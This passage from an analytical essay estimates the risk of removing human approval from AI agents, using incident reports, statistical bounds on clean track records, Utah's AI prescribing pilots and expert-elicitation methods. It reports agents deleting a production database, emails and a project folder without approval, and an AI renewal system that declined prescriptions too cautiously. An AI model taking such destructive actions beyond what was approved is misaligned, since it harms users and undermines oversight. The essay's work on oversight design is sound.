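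It was harder to tell whether the deletion was irreversible. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with the data. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

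The deletion could be reversed. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion. An estimate made on the Saturday would have counted three months of bookings as permanently lost, while one made a few days later would have counted a weekend of disruption and a lot of emergency work.

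This supports the second premise, but the disruption itself did harm. Restoring the old backup also created new problems, because recent customers were still in the payment system but no longer had accounts in the database.

### The inbox that Yue couldn't stop from a phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to delete but do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, which was much bigger, it started deleting emails without her approval.

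According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when an agent condenses earlier text to make room for more. Her approval step existed only as a sentence in that text. A step enforced by the software around the agent would have kept working after the agent lost the sentence.

She noticed the deletions and repeatedly told the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the computer where the agent was working. In the loss model, losses therefore accumulate until somebody reaches a control that works. If an agent deletes two messages a second and its user needs a minute to get to the right machine, the user loses 120 messages even if they notice immediately.

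The harm an agent does by deleting emails depends on whether they can be restored. Gmail keeps deleted mail in a bin for 30 days, and someone who finds it there can restore it in minutes. An agent that also empties the bin does far more harm while working at the same speed.

The third premise, that speed makes interruption harder, doesn't imply that people will interrupt a slow agent in time. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe shared an agent's admission that it had deleted a whole application folder. The agent wrote that the command had been running for more than 16 minutes. The files may have gone in the first few seconds, with the command hanging afterwards, but if the deletion was that slow, someone had plenty of time to stop it and nobody did.

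### When the backup fails

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the entire edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and found that a person had deleted it by mistake, with no AI involved. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted it. The case is therefore not evidence of how often agents make mistakes, but it is still a good test of the second premise, since a backup protects against a careless person and a careless agent in the same way.

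The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so TV4's programme director could say that only time was lost. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that editors have to recut every episode and that the premiere has moved from 22 November into 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. At $60 an hour, every 100 eight-hour days cost $48,000.

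Even a small chance that a backup will fail can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose the backup in the file-deletion example has a 1 in 20 chance of not working. The expected loss from the accident is then 95% of $600 plus 5% of $48,218, or about $2,980, and four-fifths of that comes from the case where the backup fails. If a team assumed the backup would work, it would underestimate the value of approval by a factor of five.

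Backups also need to be independent of the data they protect. PocketOS lost its volume backups because the same request deleted the data and the backups, much as two automated reviewers can miss the same harmful action. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, did better when Google Cloud deleted its data in 2024 because it kept backups elsewhere. Customers still couldn't see their balances for a few weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

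### Reversibility is easy to misjudge

Relying on undo is risky because people often don't know beforehand which actions they can undo. At Railway, this depended on how a deletion was made. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but if an agent deleted the same volume through the programming interface, the deletion took effect immediately.

At least one other customer ran into this problem. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, they asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Railway has since added the same delay to its API. A single label calling volume deletion reversible would have been right for the website but wrong for the API, and the correct label for the API changed a few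 weeks later.

The type of action also doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. SmarterArticles describes an example from research on overeager coding agents in which a cleanup deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of a live system's login details. Most of those deletions may have been harmless, but deleting the login details was not, because no other copy existed. The command itself doesn't show whether a file has another copy.

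A team that wrongly treats an irreversible action as reversible removes the approval step and may suffer the whole loss, while the opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary prompt. This favours asking for approval when in doubt, but only up to a point. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose sorting actions by reversibility and impact because too many prompts lead people to approve by reflex. It is better to reduce the doubt by practising restoring the data, which also gives the team a recovery time to use in its estimate.

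### Leaks, small steps and unnoticed errors

Restoring a backup doesn't undo a leak. If an agent posts private code on a public forum, deleting the post won't erase other people's copies or their memory of it. Some leaks can be partly remedied, for example by revoking a leaked password before anyone uses it, but there is no equivalent for a customer's medical history. A leak also takes a fraction of a second, so approval in advance is worth a lot if the approver can see what the agent is about to send.

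Actions that are reversible one at a time can be irreversible together. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup to free up space, which seems safe because the live database still holds the data. An hour later it runs a migration on the live database, which seems safe because a backup is supposed to exist. An approver or automated reviewer who judges each action separately could reasonably allow both. Huang and Zhou make the general point that actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and recommend nested limits on files, network access, request rates and spending to contain the damage.

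Speed limits are especially useful in the loss model because they reduce the damage per second. If the cleanup script had been limited to deleting 10 live files a second, it would have needed 80 minutes to delete all 48,218. A developer who took a full minute to stop it would have lost 600. The limit would slow legitimate cleanups just as much.

Finally, people can undo an error only if they notice it. If the name-field migration breaks the live website, customers complain within minutes and the developer restores the old column. But if the migration runs without an error message and puts part of some surnames in the first-name column, nobody may notice for months. By then the company may have overwritten the backups from before the migration, and any that remain won't include customers added since. This migration was initially as easy to reverse as the one that broke the website, but it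 became harder to reverse while the error went unnoticed.

A later review can replace approval only if it happens while the action can still be undone and is likely to find the problem. Both approvers and later reviewers may miss hidden errors, but a reviewer who can examine the results has more evidence. For errors that show up only in the results, a review the next morning with a working backup could easily be better than approval in advance.

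### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when its future value untouched is uncertain. Developers who wait can still build later, but those who build now can't go back if they learn that preservation was worth more. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes waiting valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Comparing the expected costs and benefits of building today, as if it were now or never, leaves out that value.

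The same reasoning applies to the migration, with invented numbers. Running it is worth $100 to the company, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it points to the live database, where it would do $50,000 of permanent damage. Going ahead immediately has a positive expected value, about $50, but checking first is better. A developer can check the configuration file in a minute, at a cost of $1. If the check always reveals the mistake, the expected value rises to about $99. Waiting for the check therefore adds about $49, or about $29 if the developer catches the mistake only 60% of the time.

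If a good backup reduces the damage to $500, the expected loss from going ahead is 50 cents. The one-minute check then costs more than it could save, even though the migration is as likely to go wrong as before.

Waiting for approval is valuable only for what somebody learns in the meantime. If an approver clicks "allow" on a migration without opening the migration file, the delay is worthless. Waiting can also do permanent harm. If an agent asks to disconnect an intruder who is copying customer records, the intruder can keep copying them until somebody approves the request.

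### Building in an undo

Software engineers were looking for ways to make more actions reversible long before AI agents. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas", which split a long operation into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it. If a travel booking fails halfway, the system cancels the hotel it has already reserved. Huang and Zhou describe agents that plan their work in this way. But a compensating step may not fully undo the original one. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and the recipient of a mistaken email can still read it after the sender apologizes.

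*Undo for Operators* (2003), by Aaron Brown and David Patterson, describes an experimental email system. An administrator could rewind it to an earlier state, repair the fault and then replay what users had done since. This avoids the worst problem with restoring an ordinary backup, which is losing everything newer. The system couldn't change what people had already read, so it gave them explanations of the discrepancies.

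Patil and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *GoEX* (2024). They argued that people find it easier to judge an action after seeing what it did than to judge the code beforehand, so a system should let the model act and then offer an undo. Where no undo exists, the system should limit the damage the action can do. The trouble approvers have with migration commands and cleanup scripts gives this argument some support. However, it doesn't hold for leaks, because the person sees the result only when it is too late.

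Another system, *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses agents to repair faults in cloud services and undoes repairs that make the service worse. A person doesn't need to notice the damage as long as it shows up in the system's measurements. A deleted backup might not show up, because the running service would be just as healthy without it.

Railway's 48-hour delay is a simpler solution. In effect, it moves the human check to the period between the request and the final deletion. If nobody objects in that time, the data is deleted, whereas an approval step keeps the data when nobody responds. The delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but it would not help a company that discovers a missing archive three weeks later.

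An undo feature alone does not justify removing approvals. Zhu and Cai argue that people should widen what an agent may do only where there is evidence that they can detect its failures and recover safely. They also note that researchers often evaluate recovery only in environments they can reset, where recovery is easy by design.

### When engineers count on a person to respond

Industries that rely on human operators have rules for when a person's reaction counts as a safeguard. In the chemical industry's layer of protection analysis, it counts only if the operator has time to act before the accident becomes unavoidable. The 2001 guide to the method generally credits a response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Its example figures assume at least 10 minutes to respond, a clear signal, and written instructions for a simple response.

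By that standard, a person watching an agent would usually earn no credit. PocketOS had nine seconds to react. The developer with the mirror had 103 seconds but no alarm until the damage was done. Saw_Moe may have had 16 minutes but apparently had no alarm either. Yue saw what was happening but had no way to stop it from where she was. Making agents slower would have fixed at most one or two of these problems.

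SPAR-H, a method that the US nuclear regulator published in 2005, uses the available time to estimate the probability of human error. It starts with a 1 in 100 chance that an operator misdiagnoses a problem and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they carry out the response wrongly. If there is barely enough time, each chance rises tenfold. If there isn't enough, failure is certain. Extra time reduces the chance of a misdiagnosis, but only if the operator has more than 30 minutes.

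These multipliers are open to dispute, but the rule for inadequate time is hard to argue with, and a team can apply it without any probabilities. The team compares how long the agent needs to do serious damage with how long a person needs to notice, understand and stop it. If the person needs longer, the team should give the watcher a catch rate of zero for that kind of action. For example, a person who needs two minutes to understand a runaway script can't stop one that finishes in 103 seconds, however skilled they are.

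The starting figures are less useful for agents because they describe trained operators responding to instruments in a control room, whereas a developer may have left an agent running in another window. Under SPAR-H, someone with 16 minutes to spare would have a good chance of success, assuming they are watching the agent.

### Faster agents also need more approvals

Speed makes advance approval more valuable for each dangerous action, but it also makes careful review harder. Suppose an agent could take an action every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. An approver who spends 10 seconds on each can review only 360 an hour. Either the agent spends most of its time waiting, or the approver gives each action two seconds, which is too little to assess it. Requiring approval for everything because the agent is fast would therefore weaken the check on the few actions that most need it.

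Reviewers can also approve changes in batches. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's website can hold a set of changes until the user reviews them together and applies them. The reviewer then makes one decision instead of dozens, and is more likely to notice when two changes that look harmless are dangerous in combination. Batching works only for actions that can wait, because an agent that needs the result of one step to plan the next will have to stop.

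Actions can also be sorted by reversibility. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If only those calls needed approval, the approver would get about 14 requests an hour and could spend more than four minutes on each.

The weak point is deciding which actions to send to a person. A rule based on the wording of commands would have sent PocketOS's `volumeDelete` request to a person, but it could easily have let the cleanup script through, because deleting a spare copy of a project is normally safe.

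## Measuring removal directly: trials, staged release and track records

A team can measure the marginal risk of removing an approval step directly by leaving the step out for some actions and comparing losses with and without it. The team then doesn't need separate estimates of how often the agent goes wrong and how often the approver notices. This works well for mistakes that are common and do little damage. For a rare disaster, the team would need years of data and would have to let the disaster happen.

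Most of the alternatives estimate only one part of the formula.

| Design | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out approval at random | The whole marginal risk, for the actions in the trial | The team finds harm equally well with and without approval |
| Planting known harmful actions | The approver's catch rate | The planted actions are as hard to spot as real ones |
| Letting the agent continue in a copy of the system | The base rate and the loss | The copy responds as the real system would |
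| Releasing in stages | The total loss at each stage | Nothing else changes between stages |
| Counting clean approvals | An upper limit on the base rate | The approver notices harm, and the actions are independent |

### Leaving out approval at random

Suppose the agent in the worked example has a human approver but no automated reviewer. The team sets the software to skip the approval prompt for a random half of the low-stakes actions, such as file edits and commands in a test environment. About 10 in 10,000 actions do harm without approval, compared with 4 in 10,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 30,500 actions in each group, which takes this agent less than three weeks. Skipping the prompts lets about 18 more harmful actions through, at a cost of roughly $9,000.

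If an automated reviewer is also in place, both rates are five times lower and the trial needs about 305,000 actions in total, which takes three months.

The same trial would cost about $900,000 if each harmful action did $50,000 of damage, so it is practical only for low-stakes actions. The results may not apply to actions such as payments, which approvers may review more carefully.

A trial that skips individual approval prompts also misses changes in developers' behaviour, because a developer who still gets half the prompts can't leave the agent running overnight. If the team instead removes all low-stakes prompts for half of its developers, chosen at random, the comparison includes any riskier work those developers hand over to the agent. This second trial needs more data because one developer's habits affect thousands of actions.

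Finding the harm is the hardest part. Nobody will inspect 61,000 actions closely, so the team has to rely partly on problems that developers report. A developer who approved a command an hour ago may recognise its effects sooner than one who never saw it. The group without approval would then report a smaller share of its harm, and the trial would make removal look safer than it is.

### What would have happened without the approver

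A team that plants harmful actions doesn't have to search for harm, because it already knows which actions are bad. The test measures the catch rate, but not how often the agent makes such mistakes. If the planted actions also go through the automated reviewer, the test measures the share that only the human stops, which is the factor in the formula.

Running an agent's actions in a copy of the system can show what its own mistakes would have done. Normally, when a developer refuses a migration, nobody learns whether it would have caused damage. If the migration destroys a table in the copy, the refusal prevented real damage, and if it works, the refusal was a false alarm. Running every refused action and a sample of approved ones in the copy gives an estimate of both the base rate of harmful mistakes and the loss they would cause.

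Self-driving car developers have estimated what would happen without safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel during testing and take over when they expect trouble. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. When a driver had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted another 29, about 60% of the combined total.

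The figure of 29 depends on Waymo's own simulator, including its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. But a car's next few seconds are fairly easy to simulate compared with an agent's next hour, which may depend on outside services and replies from colleagues. A copy works well for a database migration if the team can duplicate the database, but poorly for an email to a customer, because it can't show what the customer would do. The longer the agent continues in the copy, the less its situation resembles the real one.

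### What a clean record rules out

Many teams run no experiment at all. They approve an agent's actions for a while, and if nothing goes wrong, they stop checking.

A standard calculation shows how little a short record of this kind establishes. If an agent fails in a share ε of its actions, and each action is independent of the others, the probability of N actions without a failure is (1 − ε)^N. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

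**(1 − ε)^N = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)**

For large N, this is close to 3 divided by N. The last column of the table converts each bound into marginal risk, using the worked example's 100,000 actions a month, 60% catch rate and $500 loss, and assuming no automated reviewer.

| Clean actions | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Monthly risk added at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | $7.8 million |
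| 59 | 5% | $1.5 million |
| 598 | 0.5% | $150,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $30,000 |

The agent in the worked example has a true failure rate of 0.1% of its actions, so removing its approver adds $30,000 a month in risk. Ten approvals with no failures can't rule out a failure rate about 260 times higher.

The 25.9% is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that this chance would be 1 in 12 if every failure rate had been equally likely before any actions were observed.

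An agent also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that fails in exactly 0.1% of its actions has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 actions without a failure. It would need to fail no more than about once in 4,300 actions to have an even chance.

### Waiting for a clean run

Taneja and Weber use this bound to decide when an agent can stop asking for approval. The operator chooses a tolerable failure rate for each kind of action, and the agent needs enough approvals in a row to show that its failure rate is below that level. Each rejection resets the count to zero. Both researchers work for Pheo, which sells the approval product they evaluate.

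| Kind of action | Tolerable failure rate | Approvals needed in a row | Expected approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, tests and documentation | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Merges and changes to core code | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| A stricter example | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The resets make the totals much higher than the required runs. Taneja and Weber concede that several hundred approvals may be plausible for frequent, low-stakes actions but not for rarer ones. The different tolerances are also a proposal, since their product applies one threshold to every kind of action that can lose its approval step.

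The expected totals are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator tolerates. A better agent needs far fewer commands. If it fails on 0.5% of its shell commands, it needs about 69 on average to get 59 in a row without a failure.

But an agent that fails 10% of the time, twice the tolerable rate, will also eventually get 59 approvals in a row, after about 5,000 actions on average. At 100,000 actions a month, that takes about a day and a half. The 95% confidence applies to a single batch of 59 actions chosen in advance, so it doesn't hold if the operator restarts the count after every rejection and stops at the first clean run.

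The operator can largely avoid this by keeping the whole history, so that 59 approvals after 500 rejections count for less than 59 approvals after none. Taneja and Weber mention a statistical method that does this, though they suggest it for reducing the number of approvals. They haven't adopted it, partly because a simple count is easier for an auditor to check.

Even a valid bound of 0.5% allows many failures in a busy system. Taneja and Weber point out that an agent at that rate would fail about five times in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. The risk of wrongly removing approval also grows with the number of separate counts a company keeps. With 100 counts, each for an agent just above its tolerable rate, about five agents would pass by luck if each were tested once at 95% confidence.

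### The selection problem

Nearly every track record comes from an agent that somebody was supervising. The operator needs to know how often the agent would fail without supervision, and a record of approved actions doesn't show this.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and an approver stops 49 of the harmful ones. A manager who reads only the incident log sees one incident, a failure rate of about 0.1%, and may conclude that the agent no longer needs an approver. Without the approver, the same proposals would have caused 50 incidents. The log understates the risk of removing approval more as the approver gets better at stopping harmful actions.

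Treating each refusal as a failure, as Taneja and Weber do, is an improvement, but the result still depends on the approver. Suppose the only failures anyone records are the harmful actions that the approver refuses. A run of approvals then limits the base rate multiplied by the catch rate. To get a limit on the base rate alone, the team has to divide:

**upper bound on base rate = upper bound on refusal rate ÷ catch rate**

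After 59 approvals in a row, the upper bound on the refusal rate is about 5%. If the approver catches 60% of harmful actions, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 8%. If the approver catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the true rate could be as high as 36%. If the approver catches none, the approvals put no upper limit on the true rate, however many there are.

A team can do better by checking a random sample of approved actions for harm that the approver missed, but the sample has to be large. In the worked example, the human approver misses 4 harmful actions in every 10,000, so an audit of 1,000 approved actions would probably find none.

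Even a perfect count of harmful proposals would give only the base rate with approval in place. After a developer refuses a migration, the agent may look for a safer way to do the task. Without the refusal, it would carry on from a damaged database. A developer answering approval prompts may also notice that the agent has misunderstood the task and correct it before it proposes anything worse. Without the approval step, those corrections would be lost, so the base rate could rise.

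Taneja and Weber write that they know of no way to close this gap using approval records alone. A team has to let some actions run without approval, either in the real system or in a copy of it.

### Related actions, new models and tired approvers

The clean-record bound also assumes that every action is a separate test of the agent, which is rarely true. If a developer gives one instruction and the agent edits 59 files, a single misunderstanding could make all 59 edits wrong, so the 59 approvals are closer to one test than to 59.

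Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of actions in a session and ρ is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With 20 actions per session and a correlation of 0.3, 598 approvals count as about 89 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.5% to 3.3%. The correlation is invented, and a team would need records from many sessions to estimate its own.

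A record also goes out of date when the agent's model, instructions or tools are updated, or when it takes on a new kind of task, because any of these can change how the agent fails. Discarding the old record after every update is the safest approach, but a team that updates monthly might never collect enough approvals for anything except the agent's most frequent actions. Keeping the old record assumes that the new version is at least as reliable. Rerunning past tasks in a test environment gives some evidence for that assumption, with much less effort than building a new record.

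*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes withdrawing an agent's autonomy automatically when people correct it more often or when its tasks become unfamiliar. In a small demonstration, an AI adviser was moved to a new topic. Its average quality score fell only slightly, from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. Because a model assigned the scores and there were only about 40 prompts, the demonstration mainly shows that an average can hide a decline in one respect. Automatic withdrawal also requires people to keep checking the agent's work. Once they step in only for exceptions, they may correct the agent less often because they see less of what it does.

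Their rule for granting autonomy has a related weakness. An agent can advance when people correct it rarely and less often than they did three review periods earlier, provided a person authorises the change. But approvers also make fewer corrections when they get tired. In the long-term study of code review by Yu and colleagues, requests for changes fell by half as people reviewed more agent-written code. Under this rule, that drop would count as progress by the agent, whatever its cause.

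Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring reviewers and periodically planting errors. When reviewers make fewer corrections to real work, the agent has probably improved if they still catch the planted errors, but they have probably become less careful if they miss more of those too.

A rule that ends prompts after a set number of approvals can encourage carelessness. An approver who is tired of shell prompts and knows that 59 approvals will end them has a good reason to click "allow" without checking each command.

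### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing staged removal of approval in medicine. In October 2026 the state approved an AI that writes first-time acne prescriptions, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The company, Nolla Health, described three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports:

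1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

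To move to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Two physicians have approved each of those prescriptions, so that bound applies to the AI and the physicians together, not to the AI alone.

The agreement target is more informative about the AI, because physicians judge everything it proposes, including the prescriptions they reject. But even with 95 agreements out of 100, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless differences of opinion. Two independent reviewers should help here, because the company can compare the AI's disagreements with each physician to the physicians' disagreements with each other.

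Stage two removes advance approval, so it gives the first direct evidence of what happens without it. If 500 patients had no serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of such events would fall to about 0.6%. That result would still depend on weekly review, since a physician who finds a bad prescription can tell the patient to stop using it. Later samples will accumulate slowly. Showing that fewer than 1% of prescriptions contain an error takes 299 reviewed cases without one, or about 3,000 prescriptions if a physician reviews 10% of them.

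The pilot has limited time to collect them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from launch unless the state extends it, and the first two stages take at least 12 weeks. Nolla chose acne partly because it is "well understood, low risk". That makes acne a sensible place to remove approval, but success there would provide little evidence about more dangerous drugs.

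Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how much the definition of agreement matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, which raised the share of renewals that at least one physician agreed with to 97%. The AI would meet Nolla's 95% target only if agreement from either physician counts.

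The 97% figure is the more flattering one because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. Doctronic's own physicians also did the reviews, although the state has started an independent review. When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time, so removing their review could also deny some patients medicine they should get.

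About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, so this is another safety record of an AI under human review. The office also said it was too early for firm conclusions.

According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time. If they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2%. But the pilot covers about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. The bound applies to the average renewal in that mix, so the AI could still be consistently wrong about an uncommon drug.

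### Harms too rare to count

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars, estimates how much testing is needed when the harms are rare. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

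The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose 1 in a million actions destroys something worth $1 million. At 100,000 actions a month, this adds $100,000 to the monthly expected loss, twice the loss in the worked example with no safeguards. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 3 million actions without a failure, or two and a half years, and the team would almost certainly have changed its model by then. A first year without a failure would provide only limited reassurance, because an agent this dangerous has about a 30% chance of causing no such disaster in a year.

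A large vendor could collect 3 million actions very quickly by combining its customers' data, but it would then face the problem that Utah faces with its 190 drugs. The typical customer may keep the live database's password away from the agent, while one company leaves it in a configuration file. Millions of safe actions at other companies are weak evidence that the agent is safe at that one. The vendor could also miss disasters, because customers don't always report them.

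A team can also count milder events that could have become disasters. Waymo's figures included minor contacts as well as collisions. For an agent, the team could count attempts to reach the live database during a task that concerns only the test copy, including attempts that fail because the agent lacks the password. These attempts are far more common than destroyed databases, so the team can measure changes within weeks. To convert the count into expected loss, the team must estimate what share of attempts would end in disaster, and it has to rely on judgment for that unless it has already had several disasters.

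### Relaxing approval as evidence accumulates

Companies are often told to relax approval as performance data show that an agent is reliable, instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. This is good advice for frequent actions whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. For file edits, a team could run a randomised trial within a month, restore anything that went wrong and bring back approval prompts if the results were bad.

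The advice is much weaker when the performance data consist of approvals, which depend on the approver as well as the agent. Before relaxing approval, a team should at least know how many planted errors its approvers catch and how the agent behaves without approvers in a copy of the system. It should then remove approval for a small random share of actions, because removing it everywhere at once leaves no comparison group.

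Teams may never have the performance data they need for rare, irreversible actions. Taneja and Weber's system sorts actions into 33 kinds and always requires approval for 13 of them, including deploying software and deleting a repository, however good the agent's record is. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that approval works. If approvers miss most of the destructive commands that a team plants among their prompts, the team needs a better safeguard, such as taking away the agent's access.

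## Expert judgment and its record

A team that has never lost a live database must still estimate how often its agent would destroy one. Counting near misses helps, but someone has to judge what share of them would have destroyed a database.

Experts may have to estimate any factor in the formula for marginal risk. When a vendor releases a new model, nobody has counted how often it goes wrong on a particular company's work. A team may know how often its approvers catch planted shell commands, but not how often they catch a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to plant. Extreme losses are the hardest to estimate, because experts have to judge both how often such losses happen and how large they could be.

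### Asking a question that has an answer

People asked "How risky would it be to stop approving migrations?" tend to give an unstructured rating, such as "low" or 3 out of 10. Two people can give the same rating while imagining losses that differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody can later show that either was wrong. Trained CVSS assessors often disagreed even with written definitions.

Structured elicitation starts by asking experts to estimate a quantity that somebody could in principle count, such as how many of the next 10,000 migrations an agent proposes with its current access would damage the live database if nobody checked them. Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, a range and written reasons. The organiser then combines the answers by a rule chosen in advance.

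The question put to experts also has to match the formula that uses their answer. If an automated reviewer will stay in place, the experts should estimate how often a human would stop a harmful migration that the reviewer had allowed. If they estimate the human's overall catch rate instead, the team will probably overstate what the human adds.

### Cooke's classical model

Most ways of combining experts give each of them an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988 that organisers should test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. Their method, known as the classical model, has five steps:

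1. The organiser writes about ten calibration questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser knows them or soon will. One might be how many of last quarter's migrations the developers had to reverse.
2. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with even odds, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding.
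3. The organiser scores the expert's statistical accuracy, which is how well these stated chances match the results.
4. The organiser scores how informative the ranges are. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
5. The organiser multiplies the two scores, drops anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and weights the remaining experts by the product. The same weights then apply to the questions nobody can answer.

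For the third step, the organiser sorts the true answers into four groups: below the low value, between low and middle, between middle and high, and above the high value. A perfectly calibrated expert should have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in these groups over the long run. With N questions, the organiser calculates:

**mismatch = 2N × sum over the four groups of [observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)]**

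Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

In the following invented example, three people answer ten calibration questions. The second column shows how many true answers fell in each group.

| Expert | True answers by group | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
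|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Security engineer | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 20% |
| Product manager | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0% |

The product manager's narrow ranges missed five of the ten answers, when about one miss would be normal. The engineer's ranges contained all ten answers but were so wide that they gave little information. The method uses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score, which in this example excludes the product manager.

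The team then asks what share of the agent's attempts to reach the live database would destroy it. The administrator estimates 1%, the engineer 4% and the manager 20%. Equal weights give 8.3%, while the performance weights give 1.6%. If the agent makes ten attempts a month and each loss of the database costs $50,000, the expected loss is about $42,000 a month with equal weights and $8,000 with performance weights.

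The organiser should also average the experts' whole probability distributions. A common shortcut is to average their low, middle and high values separately. If two experts give narrow ranges far apart, the shortcut produces a narrow range in between, where neither of them thinks the truth lies. Averaging the distributions gives weight to both experts' ranges. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the shortcut failed a basic test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

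### Tests on held-out questions

Weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of 45 early studies, when the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this is little evidence of how well the weights work on other questions.

Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on 33 later studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest, averaging the results over every such split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in 1,000. The typical advantage in the combined score shrank from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to 1.4 on the held-out ones.

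That advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy on held-out questions was only about three-quarters as high. A range that is too narrow could leave out the rare disaster a team is worried about, so equal weights are a reasonable choice for extreme losses.

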